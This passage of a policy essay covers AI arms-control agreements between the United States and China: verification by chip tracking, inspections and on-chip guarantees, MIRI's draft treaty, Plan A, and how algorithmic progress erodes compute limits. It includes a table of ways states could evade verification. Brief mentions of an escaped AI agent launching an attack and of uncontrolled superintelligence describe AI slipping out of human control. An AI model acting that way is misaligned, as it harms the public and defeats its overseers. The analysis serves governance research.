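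Whether a deal is possible depends on how far the laggard is behind the leader. If near-term advances in AI are worth little, the leader can persuade a laggard to stay out of the race if it is far enough behind. If those advances and the final prize are both valuable, the laggard has to be close enough to make the leader bargain. Stafford and Trager also find that some deals survive even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

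A promise to share the benefits after winning the AI race is much less believable because the winner may be too strong to punish for breaking it. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) gives the example of China promising to still let Western states build their own systems if it wins.

The nuclear record is encouraging, with some reservations. About 40 countries are capable of building nuclear weapons, and nine have done so. Stafford and Trager credit civilian nuclear assistance with part of this restraint, but alliances also protected many countries that gave up the bomb. India, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974.

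AI knowledge may be even harder to separate into safe and dangerous parts, because the same training method can improve both a medical model and a cyberweapon. Safety research is less risky to share, but it may not be valuable enough to persuade rivals to hold back. Online access to finished models is more valuable, but the leader can cut it off, as it could a monthly payment.

### When a rival is about to deploy

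Suppose a government has strong evidence that a rival will be able to deploy far more powerful AI within two years. It can accept this, negotiate terms beforehand, or try to stop the rival by force or pressure.

Great powers have sometimes accepted a rival's advance. When only the United States had nuclear weapons in the 1940s, it didn't attack the Soviet Union to stop it from building its own. Accepting a rival's advance in AI avoids a war, but the rival alone then decides how much safety testing is enough and what the system is for.

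Coercion could mean sanctions, sabotage or military strikes. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran rebuilt its programme. Such attacks usually delay a determined state without stopping it, and they would be far more dangerous against a country with nuclear weapons.

An agreement would have to cover both the tests a system must pass before deployment and how its owner may use it. Most governments would probably accept a ban on deploying a system that nobody can control, but they would find it harder to agree on military research or surveillance. A state that has already deployed decisive AI has little reason to accept limits. Before deploying it, the same state might prefer an agreement to years of sanctions and sabotage.

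Iran made such a trade in 2015, when it accepted nuclear limits in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that deal in 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. Both the weaker and the stronger state have to worry that the other will break the agreement.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China are the two states that a treaty on frontier AI must include. They have begun to discuss AI, though neither has agreed to develop it more slowly. After Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents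 would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

Both governments can join this arrangement without giving up any capability. A warning that an attack came from an escaped AI agent, not a government, could also prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. But the White House wants to keep the talks narrow. Michael Kratsios, the director of its science and technology office, said they must not "drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

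Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. VOA reported that no written statement after the talks included this. But the two leaders and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). The public knows about the AI understanding mainly from Bessent, who didn't define "involved" or "major".

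The understanding is probably shallow by Downs and his colleagues' test. Neither government has announced plans to let AI start a major operation alone, and in 2024 Xi and President Biden had already affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The understanding could become more demanding as the technology improves. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer could approve every recommendation within seconds and still count as "involved" in the decision.

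Bessent insisted that the understanding had nothing to do with competition and that the United States must stay ahead. Trump said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but also that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Trump has said the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology.

China has been less blunt, but its plans also favour speed. In 2017, its government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and its "AI Plus" plan of 2025 calls for rapid adoption across the economy. The plans neither propose nor rule out a joint limit. China is more open than the United States to global institutions, and in 2025 it proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation.

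Chatham House (2026) argues that geopolitical rivals can't trust mutual limits on military capabilities, and that rapid progress may become politically possible only when the consequences of inaction become too severe. The Shenzhen understanding is consistent with this argument because it limits how the two militaries use AI but leaves them free to develop it.

### Two large players instead of many

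Barrett's theory gives more reason to expect cooperation between two countries than among two hundred. For climate change, VoxEU's *global environmental problems need regional solutions* recommends negotiating with only the twenty or so largest emitters. For frontier AI, the equivalent group is the United States and China, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, makes them the first members of its governing council. Gan also expects cooperation to be easier when there are few players and they share a large stake.

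Suppose a cut costs 5 again and is worth 3 to each country. If only two countries exist, each gains 1 when both cut, and neither can leave without ending the agreement. If a third country appears, the other two still cut together. The newcomer stays out because it gets 6 without cutting and would get only 4 by joining. An AI agreement between the United States and China could therefore hold for a while because other countries are far behind, but it would eventually have to deal with them. Together, the two governments could then put strong pressure on an outsider by denying it most of the chips, computing power and customers it needs.

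Having only two players also makes agreement harder in some ways. Under the Montreal Protocol, a country that refused to join faced trade restrictions from many others. If China or the United States refuses, there is no larger coalition to punish it. Each also worries more about what the other gains. Suppose an agreement is worth 1 to the United States and 2 to China, and each government subtracts 60% of its rival's gain from its own. The United States then values the agreement at −0.2 and refuses it, though the agreement would make it better off. Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that this concern is strongest between two states and fades as the number of states grows.

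Matching promises, which companies could make to one another, might also work between two countries. If an emissions cut costs the country making it 5 and is worth 3 to each country, a country loses 2 by cutting alone but gains 1 if its cut makes the other cut as well. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* warns that promises to match are only cheap talk if both countries can go back on them.

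## Treaties: checking that states comply

A state that promises to limit its AI development may gain by breaking the promise in secret, so its rivals will want evidence that it is complying. Verification involves three steps, and each can fail. A state has to observe what its rival is doing, judge whether that breaks the treaty, and respond in time to make a difference. If each step works 80% of the time, all three work only about half the time.

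The steps also take time. In the earlier example where a hidden lead has a 10% chance each month of becoming permanent, the threat of a response deters cheating only if the response comes within eight months. If a government takes three months to notice a secret training run, four to decide that it is a violation and three to restart its own programme, it responds two months too late.

States can take years to settle whether something they have detected violates a treaty. In 1983, American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow an early-warning radar. Soviet officials insisted that it tracked objects in space, and admitted only in 1989 that it broke the treaty. Even when a state correctly identifies a violation, it may have no good response. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile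 that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty prohibited. Russia denied it and had deployed the missile by 2017. The United States left the treaty in 2019, which freed it to build similar missiles but did not remove Russia's.

### Inspections can reveal too much

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that states keep paying for arms races they could avoid by agreement because the inspections needed to show that a state is complying may also reveal information that helps a rival attack it. If no level of access can reassure one state without endangering the other, both keep arming even though they would prefer a treaty.

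The payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier sections can illustrate this. Let a be the share of a state's programme that inspectors see, and suppose this is also their chance of catching a cheat. A state that complies gets 2.5. A cheat gets 3.2 if nobody notices and 1.0 if inspectors catch it, because its rival then races too. Complying is at least as good when:

2.5 ≥ 3.2(1 − a) + 1.0a

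Inspections deter cheating when a, the share of a state's programme that inspectors see, is at least 32%. But inspections also expose military secrets, whether the state complies or cheats. Suppose the state would lose 3 if inspectors saw everything, and proportionally less if they saw less. Joining the treaty is then worth 2.5 − 3a and racing is worth 1.0, so the state accepts inspectors who see up to 50% of its programme, and a treaty is possible. If it would lose 6 under full access, it accepts no more than 25%, which is too little to deter cheating.

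Coe and Vaynman examine the rivalries among the great powers between the world wars, the superpower rivalry in the Cold War, and Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. These cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq had reason to fear that UN weapons inspectors would help the United States find targets, and American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. The three cases fit the theory well, but the states involved also distrusted each other for other reasons, so it is hard to know how many treaties the fear of exposure prevented.

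### Missiles and microbes

The United States and the Soviet Union avoided much of this problem by limiting objects they could count from a distance. Their first agreement on strategic arms, in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers. Satellites could photograph a silo without revealing how the missile inside it worked, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. But the agreement did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry, which satellites couldn't see, and both countries kept adding warheads.

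The 1963 test-ban treaty shows how the need to detect violations can determine what states agree to ban. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union offered to allow up to three inspections a year to check for underground nuclear tests, but the United States wanted at least seven. They settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory, and both continued testing underground.

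Later treaties let inspectors in, with limits on what they could see. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, inspectors checked the destruction of 2,692 missiles. Under New START, which took effect in 2011, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while covers hid the warheads' design, so each side revealed fewer secrets without making cheating harder to catch. New START inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

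Biological weapons are much harder to inspect. A laboratory can use the same equipment to make vaccines and weapons, and a small stock of bacteria can grow into a large one within days. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons, but it has no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. The United States suspected a violation, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president admitted the truth only in 1992.

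Negotiators later drafted an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would expose government and company secrets and still fail to catch cheats. Coe and Vaynman say an inspection system has to avoid both problems.

### What inspectors could count in AI

Some parts of AI development are easier to check than others. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which few factories can make. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that inspectors can measure computing power and that only a small number of companies have enough of it. A data centre with 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, uses roughly 140 megawatts, so it is easy to find.

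*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares two ways to track chips. Inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately to count chips and install cameras, but the host country would have to let them in. Chips could also report their own locations, which requires fewer visits but more trust in the hardware.

| What to check | How | How a state could evade it |
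|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records and inspectors' counts | Buy from smugglers |
| Data centres | Satellite images and power use | Scatter chips across ordinary buildings |
| Large training runs | Records of computing jobs, with random checks | Disguise training as service to customers |
| Internal use | Auditors inside the company | Label research as routine work |
| Algorithms | Interviews and whistleblowers | Keep an idea within a small team |
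| Stolen weights | Mostly intelligence work | Copy them onto a portable drive |
| Small training runs | Very little | Use a few chips in an office |

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte per parameter, fits on a one-terabyte drive. A state could therefore obey every limit on training and still obtain a forbidden model by stealing it.

Even inside a known data centre, it is hard to tell what the chips are doing. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every computing job so that auditors can check how much computing goes to research on new capabilities. They concede that their basic method could not withstand determined cheating, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. That may be accurate enough to verify a 50% cut in research computing, but not a 5% cut.

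American export controls give some idea of how well governments can track chips. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that smuggled chips provide around a third of China's AI computing power, and possibly most of it. Tracking should work better under a treaty because China would help find the chips, but governments can't find them all from sellers' records alone.

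A finished model may also reveal which chips its developer used. The researcher Will Depue found that a model's weights can keep traces of the random numbers it started with, which depend on the type of chip. According to Fakti.bg's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets*, the method identified the right chips for all 24 models whose hardware was already public, and it linked six Chinese models to Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips. But the traces don't show where the chips were, and a Chinese company could have rented them abroad. The method also needs access to the weights, so it can't help with a model that a government keeps secret.

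### A treaty that stops large training runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, published a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would halt the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades, while people continued to use existing systems. It sets limits in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations that a training run performs:

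- Below 10²² FLOP, developers may train freely.
- From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, they need approval and monitoring.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal.

The treaty's upper limit on training compute is low enough to prohibit anyone from training another model on the scale of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, though it would leave both in use. By the draft's figures, training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B.

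Governments would find existing chips through sales records, mandatory reporting, power use, spying and surprise inspections, then move them into monitored facilities. Nobody would be allowed to keep a group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s anywhere else. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect many universities and small companies.

That limit protects the upper threshold much better than the lower one. Sixteen H100s running at half their rated speed for 8-bit arithmetic would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only about a week to reach 10²². Anyone with a legal, unmonitored group of chips could therefore do training that requires approval, with little chance of inspectors noticing.

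With better methods, a developer can build a more capable model within the same FLOP limit. The draft therefore bans research that advances general AI or would undermine verification. According to the draft, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, few enough for governments to interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since a new method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

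Compliance with the research ban is the hardest to judge fairly. Inspectors can measure whether a training run exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP, but they would often have to argue over whether a paper on more efficient medical models also advances general AI. Yet dropping the ban would let a state make dangerous progress while complying with every computing limit.

The draft's penalties begin with diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If those fail, members may "disrupt, slow, or impede" a country's work on superintelligence by other means. Doing so against a nuclear power could start a war. Members would also have little time, because 10,000 H100s at the same speed would pass the upper limit in about 28 hours. A model of that size would not necessarily be dangerous, but a state that took over its own monitored data centres could go much further within weeks. The authors acknowledge this problem, but they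 chose to keep the world's AI chips so that people could still use existing AI. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might give other countries a decade or more to respond.

They also concede that the treaty would give up some benefits of better AI, end America's lead, hurt industry and financial markets, expose some secrets to inspectors and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They say the political will for it does not exist and suggest starting with smaller steps to build confidence. Their argument for accepting these drawbacks depends on how likely an uncontrolled catastrophe is, so a government that considers the risk negligible has little reason to sign.

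### The verified pause in Plan A

Plan A also relies on controlling chips, but it would let AI development resume. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a fictional history in which the United States and China reach a deal in 2029. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, both countries declare their computing power, and the world stops all new training while negotiators work out the details. Training then resumes under a capability limit that both countries raise together, until a longer pause in 2035.

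The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Introducing Plan A*, written by a contributor to the plan, describes how the two governments would check on each other. They would jointly supervise the few companies that design and make AI chips, and move existing chips to licensed data centres called "whitesites". Each side's auditors could inspect the other's whitesites. The AI Futures Project estimates that these measures would account for 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

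Such a small share might be safe because a country that hid 1.5% of its chips would have about 66 times as many in its declared data centres. A training run that took three months on all of the declared chips would take more than 16 years on the hidden ones, if nothing else changed. But if the country had 5 million H100s, it would be hiding 75,000, enough to pass MIRI's upper limit in less than four hours. Plan A is therefore safe only if the models that a hidden project can train quickly are not yet dangerous.

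The estimates come from people who support the plan, and *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain quite uncertain. AI Futures Project estimates that a covert project in the scenario would have less than a 10% chance of success and concludes that it would not be worth trying. But a 10% chance deters a state only if it would lose more by failing than a ninth of what it would gain by succeeding, so the plan still needs a serious penalty.

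If the deal collapsed, the proposed penalty would let each side disable the chips that the other had added since signing, either with remote "kill switches" or by destroying data centres in third countries. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives the example of the United States building data centres in Mongolia and China building them in Canada, where an attack would be less likely to start a world war. This would punish a violation faster than restarting a race would. But it would also give each country a way to cripple the other's economy during an unrelated crisis, so both might hesitate to depend on it.

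Unlike MIRI's draft, Plan A requires AI research to be public, so that a secret project with fewer chips can't easily get far ahead in its methods. But governments and companies outside the agreement can learn the same methods from the published research.

### Checking a computation without seeing it

Inspectors at a whitesite need to know what the chips are doing without learning the owner's secrets. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes one method. Devices on the network cables record the data going into and out of the chips, and the data centre commits to a record of its work that it can't change later. Inspectors then choose a random sample of the recorded computations, and a machine with no outside connection repeats them to see whether the results match. The inspectors learn whether the records are accurate, but not what the model or its users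 wrote.

Random checks can be effective even when the sample is small. If 1% of the recorded computations are false, checking 300 of them gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. A state that cheats would do better to keep its forbidden work out of the records, so inspectors also have to make sure that no chips or cables bypass the recording system.

The easiest check is that a data centre is only running approved models (inference). This would be enough to verify a complete pause on training. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against relying on it alone, because verifying an agreement that allows some training requires checking how much training takes place and what kind. Plan A would need this more demanding method as soon as training resumed.

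These systems are not ready, and Astral Codex Ten expects them to take one or two years to develop. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, thinks that a treaty to pause training today would probably require shutting down data centres and using inspectors and satellites to confirm that they stayed off. That would be far more disruptive than a pause verified by these systems, because customers would lose the AI services they already use.

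Supporters call Plan A "trustless", meaning it should work even if each side expects the other to cheat. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the parties would still have to trust the original declarations, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the rules of evidence. He is right that no system removes the need for trust, but good equipment can replace trust in a rival's promises with trust in devices that both sides have tested.

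### Guarantees built into chips

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose putting the monitoring equipment inside the AI chip's sealed enclosure. A second processor would record what the chip did and could block computations that broke agreed rules. If anyone tampered with the enclosure, the device would disable itself.

Countries would first have to trust the monitoring device's design. They could develop it together and justify each choice, or each bloc could build its own monitoring processor and both could be installed in each device. The device would lock unless the two processors gave the same result, so neither bloc could benefit from a secret weakness in its own processor. Inspectors would also watch the factories and take apart a random sample of finished devices.

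Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one device in a thousand. The chance of finding at least one bad device then depends on how many there are:

| Compromised devices | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

The two authors argue that agreements could be stable under reasonable assumptions, whether chips block violations or only report them, as long as others would probably detect tampering and retaliate. In the earlier inspection example, a 32% chance of detection was enough to deter cheating. Testing one device in a thousand gives that chance when cheating requires about 380 compromised devices. A large secret training run would need thousands, so sampling could deter it. But stealing a model might take only one, which the sample would almost certainly miss.

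Chips that block violations also give other countries more time to react, since a state that cheats has to defeat the hardware before it can start training. But whoever writes the chips' rules could use them to control a rival's economy. Aarne and Petrie therefore want several approvers to agree on any change to the rules, with a basic set as a fallback. A state could also stockpile older chips that lack the new hardware, so inspectors would have to register and monitor those separately for years.

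### Would great powers accept these limits?

Emery-Xu and colleagues are sceptical of AI treaties, partly because they know of no clear precedent for one covering a powerful weapon that has no ready substitute. They note that intrusive inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency apply mainly to regional powers, and that AI may be harder to inspect than explosives. Unlike bombs, which a rival can count without weakening them, cyber weapons lose most of their value when the other side knows about them.

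The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is probably the best counter-example. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships, then the main measure of naval power. The treaty limited quality as well as numbers, capping each new ship at 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. It held for about 14 years, until Japan withdrew. But the signatories could still build cruisers, submarines and aircraft as partial substitutes, and aircraft carriers soon proved more important than battleships.

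The US–Soviet treaties limited the most powerful weapons, for which there was no substitute. But each side kept enough to destroy the other, so giving up a few hundred missiles did not leave it unable to deter an attack. A limit on AI might have to stop both countries before either had that kind of security. The Chemical Weapons Convention is better evidence on inspections. The great powers have accepted routine inspections under it since 1997, and the United States and Russia destroyed their declared stockpiles, but both had other weapons that were more useful in war.

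These cases weaken the claim but don't refute it. States have restricted important weapons, but they usually kept a substitute or a large arsenal. The lack of an exact precedent is also fairly weak evidence, because few technologies have been both decisive in war and impossible to replace.

The strongest reply to Emery-Xu and colleagues is that an uncontrolled AI would threaten the country that built it. MIRI argues in its draft that superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone. If so, a government that gave it up would not be losing a useful weapon. Gan's example assumes a 20% chance of catastrophe from advancing alone. If that chance rose above 34%, a government would do better under mutual restraint, and it would hold back as long as it trusted its rival to do the same. The threshold would be lower for a government that cared less about strategic control than Gan assumes.

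Biological weapons partly support this reply. They can infect the attacker's own population, which was one reason the United States considered them unreliable before it renounced them in 1969. The Soviet Union knew of this danger but still built its secret programme. A government may accept that uncontrolled AI would be disastrous and still believe that its own scientists can control it.

One of two alternatives that Emery-Xu and colleagues consider is non-proliferation with norms of use. It would avoid the most difficult inspections, those between the great powers that keep the technology. But AI software is much easier to copy than enriched uranium, so the excluded countries might obtain it anyway.

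The other alternative is an international monopoly, in which a single organisation controls the most advanced AI. It would require less invasive monitoring of states. If only that organisation may do large-scale training, any large training run elsewhere is a violation, so inspectors don't have to examine its purpose or its safety tests. American officials used similar reasoning in 1946, when they proposed that an international authority own the world's dangerous nuclear facilities.

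The Soviet Union rejected that plan, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the inspection system was working. A monopoly on AI would face the same dispute over who gives up their advantage first. Its members would also have to share control of an organisation more powerful than any of them, and a single theft from it could restart the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that a monopoly could erode national sovereignty, and they think it is too early to say whether a monopoly would be more feasible than non-proliferation or verified limits.

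## How technological change weakens an agreement over time

A limit on AI training can stop working even if rival governments agree to it and can check that everyone complies. Better training methods let developers build dangerous models without exceeding the limit. And as computing power grows, a country has less time to respond to a rival's secret advance.

### How fast a fixed limit loosens

Better algorithms and data keep reducing the computation developers need to reach a given level of performance. If the amount needed falls to a third each year, then after three years a training run of a fixed size can match one that would have required 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as much computation at the start. If it falls to a sixth each year, the multiple is 216.

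MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. At the faster rate, a legal run three years from now would match a run of about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP using today's methods. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest runs so far have probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. The treaty would therefore eventually permit models comparable to those it was written to prevent, unless its ban on research held.

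The draft also leaves groups of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. A group of 16 would now take about two years to reach the limit. After three years of progress, the same chips could train an equally capable model in 27 days at the slower rate, or in less than four days at the faster one. Barnett (2026) concludes in *The Closing Window* that governments would have to keep lowering the limit and monitor ever smaller groups of chips. If a single consumer chip were enough to train a dangerous model, limits on computing power would probably no longer work.

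Estimates of the rate vary widely, partly because researchers measure different things. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks to estimate how quickly the computation needed to train a model to a given capability falls. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates and relied mainly on the computation needed to run a model. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at how little computation later developers need to match a capability level that others have reached.

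| Source | Yearly gain in efficiency | Value of a fixed limit after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5 times (range 1.5 to 7.5) | 16 times |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times | 8 to 216 times |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times (range 1 to 50) | 216 times |
| MIRI | 60 times | 216,000 times |

The highest figure is most relevant to a small secret project that copies an existing model. The lower figures are probably a better guide for large legal training runs that try something new.

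A limit on computing power might also slow the algorithmic progress that undermines it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate of a 22,000-fold efficiency gain over ten years, but finds that the gain could be only 20-fold for models trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that developers needed large amounts of computing power to develop and test the biggest advances. But MIRI's limit is 100 million times higher than 10¹⁶ FLOP, which leaves researchers plenty of room to experiment.

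AI systems could also take over the research. In 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, AI progress kept accelerating even with fixed computing power and no additional human researchers. Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability. The model also leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, which a treaty limit would create.

### Keeping the terms up to date

A limit can become too strict as well as too loose. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that regulators may need to tighten a limit as fast as efficiency improves, but no faster. A model that could have crippled hospitals one year may be much less dangerous once the hospitals improve their security.

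Each way of updating an agreement makes something less certain.

| Remedy | What the parties can rely on | What becomes uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Limits that tighten on a schedule | The number for every future year | Whether the number still matches the danger |
| Capability tests | A limit tied to what models can do | Whether a model will be legal, until someone has trained it |
| Updating by a technical body | A limit that follows the evidence | Their own future obligations |
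| Review dates | A fixed occasion to renegotiate | Whether they will agree on new terms |
| Expiry clauses | A way out of bad terms | Whether any restraint will follow |
| Escape clauses | A legal response to an emergency | Whether a rival will claim an emergency |

Suppose a schedule makes the limit four times stricter each year. After three years, the limit is 3.4 times too loose if efficiency grows sixfold a year, and about four times too strict if it grows 2.5-fold. The schedule also becomes hard to enforce, because it would lower MIRI's limit from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in a little over three years, and 16 H100s can already perform 10²² FLOP in about a week.

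Capability tests, such as those in *Coordinated Pausing*, avoid this guesswork because they apply no matter how little computation went into a model. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes similar "if-then" rules that would apply once AI automates risky parts of AI research. But a test can detect a dangerous model only after someone has trained it, and Barnett notes that nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted. Tests also go out of date, as Ho and colleagues observe, because most benchmarks become too easy for new models within years or even months. OpenAI's perplexity measure has a related weakness, since it misses gains from reasoning.

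A technical body could change the limit as evidence arrives, much as members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten its controls by vote. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends reviewing such thresholds at least once a year, but yearly reviews may be too slow. If efficiency grows threefold a year, the body would have to act about every eight months to keep the limit from loosening more than twofold between reviews. It would have to act about every five months if efficiency grows sixfold a year, and about every two months if it grows sixtyfold.

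The body would also have to recognise when the rate of AI progress changes. In tests with simulated data, Ho and colleagues' method usually detected a doubling in that rate within two to three months, but it also indicated an acceleration in 38% of cases where there was none. Tightening the rules automatically in response to such a signal would often restrict developers without cause, so experts would need to check the signal first.

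### Expiry dates and escape clauses

Governments may refuse to sign a lasting agreement if they expect events to change its value to them. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, argues that limiting an agreement's duration insures them against such changes. Her model predicts that states will choose limited durations more often when uncertainty is greater or they are more averse to risk, and less often when renegotiating is expensive. These predictions fit a random sample of agreements well.

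For AI, these predictions favour different agreement lengths. The great uncertainty favours short agreements, but the United States and China would find each new negotiation slow and difficult, which favours long ones. A trial period can lead to a permanent agreement. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty first agreed to 25 years, then extended it indefinitely in 1995. New START, however, had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years, after which it lapsed without a replacement.

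Governments may also disagree about how long an agreement should last. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state expecting to grow stronger gives something up when it accepts terms that make leaving difficult. If both Washington and Beijing expect to win the AI race, both will want a short treaty that is easy to leave.

An agreement's durability depends heavily on what happens when talks to renew its limit fail. Under an ordinary expiry clause, a state that wants to race can end the limit just by blocking renewal. If the limit instead tightened automatically until the parties agreed on a new one, that state would have a reason to negotiate. It could still withdraw, but its rivals would then know that restraint had ended.

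Escape clauses let a party suspend its obligations without leaving the agreement. *The optimal design of international trade institutions* finds that they make trade agreements easier to reach and more durable, provided that using one carries a penalty agreed in advance. If the penalty is too low, governments use the clause constantly, and if it is too high, they break the agreement instead. Bagwell and Robert Staiger find that governments can benefit overall from a rule like the World Trade Organization's, which bars a government that has stopped protecting an industry from protecting it again for as long as the last protection lasted.

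Trade rules are a poor model for emergency training runs, though, because a government can't convincingly undo the training of a dangerous model the way it can remove a temporary tariff. An escape clause for AI would be safer if it covered only reversible steps, such as using an approved model for an otherwise prohibited purpose during a cyberattack.

### Why a halted leader stays ahead for a while

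Even if the limit stays up to date, countries need time to respond when a rival breaks it. Gan calculates this time for a leading country and a follower six months behind.

The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Suppose it is six units behind and gains one unit a month, 0.8 from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research. If the leader stops, the follower has less to learn from it as the gap closes. It gains only 0.6 units a month once it has closed half the gap, and little more than 0.2 near the end. It therefore needs about 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag of six months.

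In general, if a is the speed of the follower's own research, G the gap, and δ the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, the catch-up time is:

ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

In Gan's full model, research also speeds up as AI improves. Gan chose the model's inputs to give a 12-month catch-up time. With those inputs, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion.

A leader can slow down and still stay ahead indefinitely if it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In the model, that takes less than 1% of the leader's computing power, compared with 50% at full speed. But the lead is then so small that it leaves almost no time to respond to anything. Better security delays the follower more than the hardware measures Gan tests. Halving diffusion adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time, while slowing the follower's own research by a quarter adds 1.5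 months.

Some domestic speed limits do worse. Gan models a rule that makes researchers use an older AI model, which resembles Amodei's proposed waiting period. With no foreign rival, the rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 68%. When a foreign follower is racing at full speed, the rule raises the global risk from 80% to 87%. It slows the leader mainly in the late stages, so the follower draws close when both countries' models are most dangerous. These figures depend on the scenario's assumptions, but they are a reason to seek foreign restraint before imposing a long wait of this kind.

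### Why the time to respond shrinks

While both countries respect a pause, neither gains on the other. But in Gan's model they keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating later therefore catches up faster. It needs 12 months if it cheats from the start of the pause, 8.6 if it begins after one year, and 5.7 if it begins after two. Monitoring that takes ten months to detect a secret advance would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later.

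Gan's game shows when the two countries can still sustain the pause. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, m, the average monthly rate at which monitors would expose a secret advance. If the follower refuses, both race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then secretly decides whether to comply.

Gan uses the standard payoffs from the earlier prisoner's dilemma, but they now cover the whole outcome and not a single month. A cheat gets R = 1.0 if monitors expose it in time and T = 3.2 if they don't. The earlier detection-lag formula assumed a fixed delay before discovery, while here the timing is random. If the response window is w months, a secret advance goes unnoticed with probability e^(−mw). Complying is at least as good as cheating when:

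C ≥ e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R

Rearranging gives the least monitoring that deters cheating:

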